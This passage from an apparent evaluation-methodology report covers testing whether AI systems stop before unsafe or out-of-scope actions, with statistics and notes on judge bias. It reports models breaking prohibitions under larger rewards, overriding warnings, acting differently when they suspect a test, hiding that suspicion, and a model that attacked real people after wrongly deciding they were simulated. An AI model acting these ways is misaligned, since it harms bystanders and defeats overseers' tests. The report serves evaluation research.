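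Ideally, testers would insert the verdict into the system's own reasoning. Many commercial products don't let outsiders edit that text, so testers have to send the verdict as a message, which the system may treat as an order. Testers can also make the flaw gradually more obvious and see whether the system stops more often. This is easy but changes the task, so it gives weaker evidence about any particular signal.

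A team with access to activations can test the gate more directly by steering the model to strengthen or weaken the internal signal. Such steering has changed abstention rates in several models. The team should take the steering direction from prompts with no option to abstain, so that the direction doesn't simply represent a preference for abstaining. It should also try random directions of the same size, since any disturbance may change some decisions.

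The team can use the result to decide what to fix. If the team inserts a negative verdict into the 106 failed runs and the system now stops on 100 of them, the system can act on a written verdict, and a required check before each irreversible action may be enough. If it stops on only 20, it is overriding even an explicit warning, and the team probably needs software that blocks the action.

### Stakes, pressure and format

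The team can also state the stakes in the prompt. If success gains 1 point and stopping scores 0, then under Chow's rule the system should act only when its chance of success is above 50%, 75% or 90% for failure penalties of 1, 3 or 9 points, respectively. A gate for competence should stop the system more often as the penalty rises, starting with the cases where the system is least certain.

A permission gate should hold regardless of the reward for finishing the task. If the system breaks a clear prohibition more often when the team offers a larger reward, it is weighing the prohibition against the reward.

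Pressure to finish can come from a deadline or an insistent client. A harder test removes every permitted way of completing the task, as *ScopeBench* does, because a system may respect a limit only while it can still finish the task within it. The team should add the same pressure to the in-scope versions, and try neutral text of equal length, to check that the pressure changed the behaviour rather than the extra text.

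A test should give the system different amounts of impressive-looking information. Aggarwal asked seven models about future cryptocurrency prices and varied the number of market indicators shown with the questions. The models made a forecast in none of the 112 responses with no indicators, 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven. A team that tested only two indicators would have missed most of the effect.

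Testers have to repeat all of this with the product's instructions, tools and response format. Aggarwal's small trained model always declined unknowable questions about the present when it had room to reason, but declined only 20% to 28% of them when it didn't, even in a repeat of the training.

| Part of the test | With text access only | With activations as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the signal | Question a discarded copy; use output probabilities if available | Run a probe on the original |
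| Recording the action | Check the tool log | No difference |
| Varying the signal | Insert opposite verdicts; make the flaw plainer or subtler | Steer, with random directions for comparison |
| Varying stakes, pressure and format | Edit the prompt and settings | No difference |

### How much a small test can show

If a system fails at rate *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 1% and 300 runs, that chance is about 5%. A system with no failures in 300 runs could therefore still have a true failure rate of about 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 out-of-scope tasks. To rule out a rate of 0.1% or higher at the same 5% level, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

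Running 30 tasks ten times each doesn't give 300 independent results, because the system may handle all 30 well and fail on the next one. Aggarwal therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole cases instead of individual responses.

The invented audit's *J* of 0.42 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.50. Estimates for its smaller groups are much less certain. For example, the system stopped on 4 of the 20 tasks where the signal was absent, which is compatible with a true stopping rate from 8% to 42%.

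If the team trained its own gate, it should also repeat the training. Aggarwal's lowest *J* on cryptocurrency questions was 0.88 across three independent training runs, but three more runs brought the lowest down to 0.62.

### Judges and prompts that flatter the system

A tool log shows whether an agent made a transfer, but someone has to judge whether a reply was a refusal or suitably cautious. Developers often use a language model for this, and the choice of model can change the result. When GPT-5.5 judged the answers in Afrasyab's experiment, it rated 14% of its own answers as too confident, which made it the second-best of the four models. Judge models from the other three companies rated 30% of the same answers as too confident, which moved GPT-5.5 to third.

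Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, though with only 50 conversations that figure could be due to chance. Across all four models, there was some evidence that judges favoured their own company's model. The *p*-value was 0.04, the lowest this test could give, because there are only 24 ways to match four judges to four models.

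Using several judges may not solve the problem, because they can all be too lenient. The four judges approved 66% to 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four judges approved. A team should therefore have people label a sample without seeing which model wrote each answer. It should also exclude judges from the tested model's own provider. Liu and colleagues both tested GPT-5.4 and used it as their judge, so GPT-5.4's score on the tasks without a critical action depended on its own verdicts.

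The prompt can also make the gate look better than it is. Eltahir and colleagues tested 11 models on questions whose right answer they had deleted. When Qwen3-32B chose from a combined list, with an instruction that allowed it to answer "none", it still answered 99.3% of these questions. When each question had its own short list with "none of these" printed as an option, it answered 52.2%. But the model also declined 10.9% of the questions that did have a right answer, up from none.

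These rates give a *J* of 0.01 in the first format and 0.37 in the second, and the published figures imply that *J* rose in all 11 models. The printed option therefore seems to have both helped the models tell the questions apart and made them decline more often. The combined list was also a longer and harder task, so the option may not explain the whole difference. A product that never prints such an option won't get its benefit, so a team testing that product should describe the ways of stopping only as the product does.

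### When the model suspects a test

Leading models now often consider that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of unreleased models. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one of these tests.

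A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models changed their behaviour little when the models said they were in a test. But *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that adding one sentence telling models they were in an alignment test changed their judgements about starting a war and the considerations behind those judgements.

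*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of the effect's size or direction. The direction matters, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks a simulation has no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

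If the system in the invented audit suspected a test in 96% of runs, it would be unsuspicious in only eight of the 200 out-of-scope runs. Even if it stopped in none of those eight, its true rate of stopping when unsuspicious could be as high as 31%. The 47% would describe how the system behaves when it suspects a test, and the audit would provide almost no evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Pairing doesn't remove this problem, because a contradiction or a missing tool can look like a deliberate trap. Suspicion may therefore make the system stop more often on out-of-scope versions in particular, which would inflate *J*.

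In July 2026, during a security test at the AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects a simulation. That seems right for gates too, because a gate that fails whenever the system believes it is in a simulation will also fail when that belief is wrong.

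A model may recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), even models told that they were in real use indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate, so a team should base its tasks on real users' requests and keep the users' wording.

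*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of every model it examined distinguished evaluation from deployment at some layers, so a probe may also detect suspicion that the model never writes down. The team can also vary the suspicion by running each pair with a line saying it is a test, with a line saying it is real, and with neither. If *J* hardly changes, suspicion is less likely to explain the result, although the model may not have believed either line. After release, the team can check whether the system stops as often on a sample of real out-of-scope tasks as it did in the audit.
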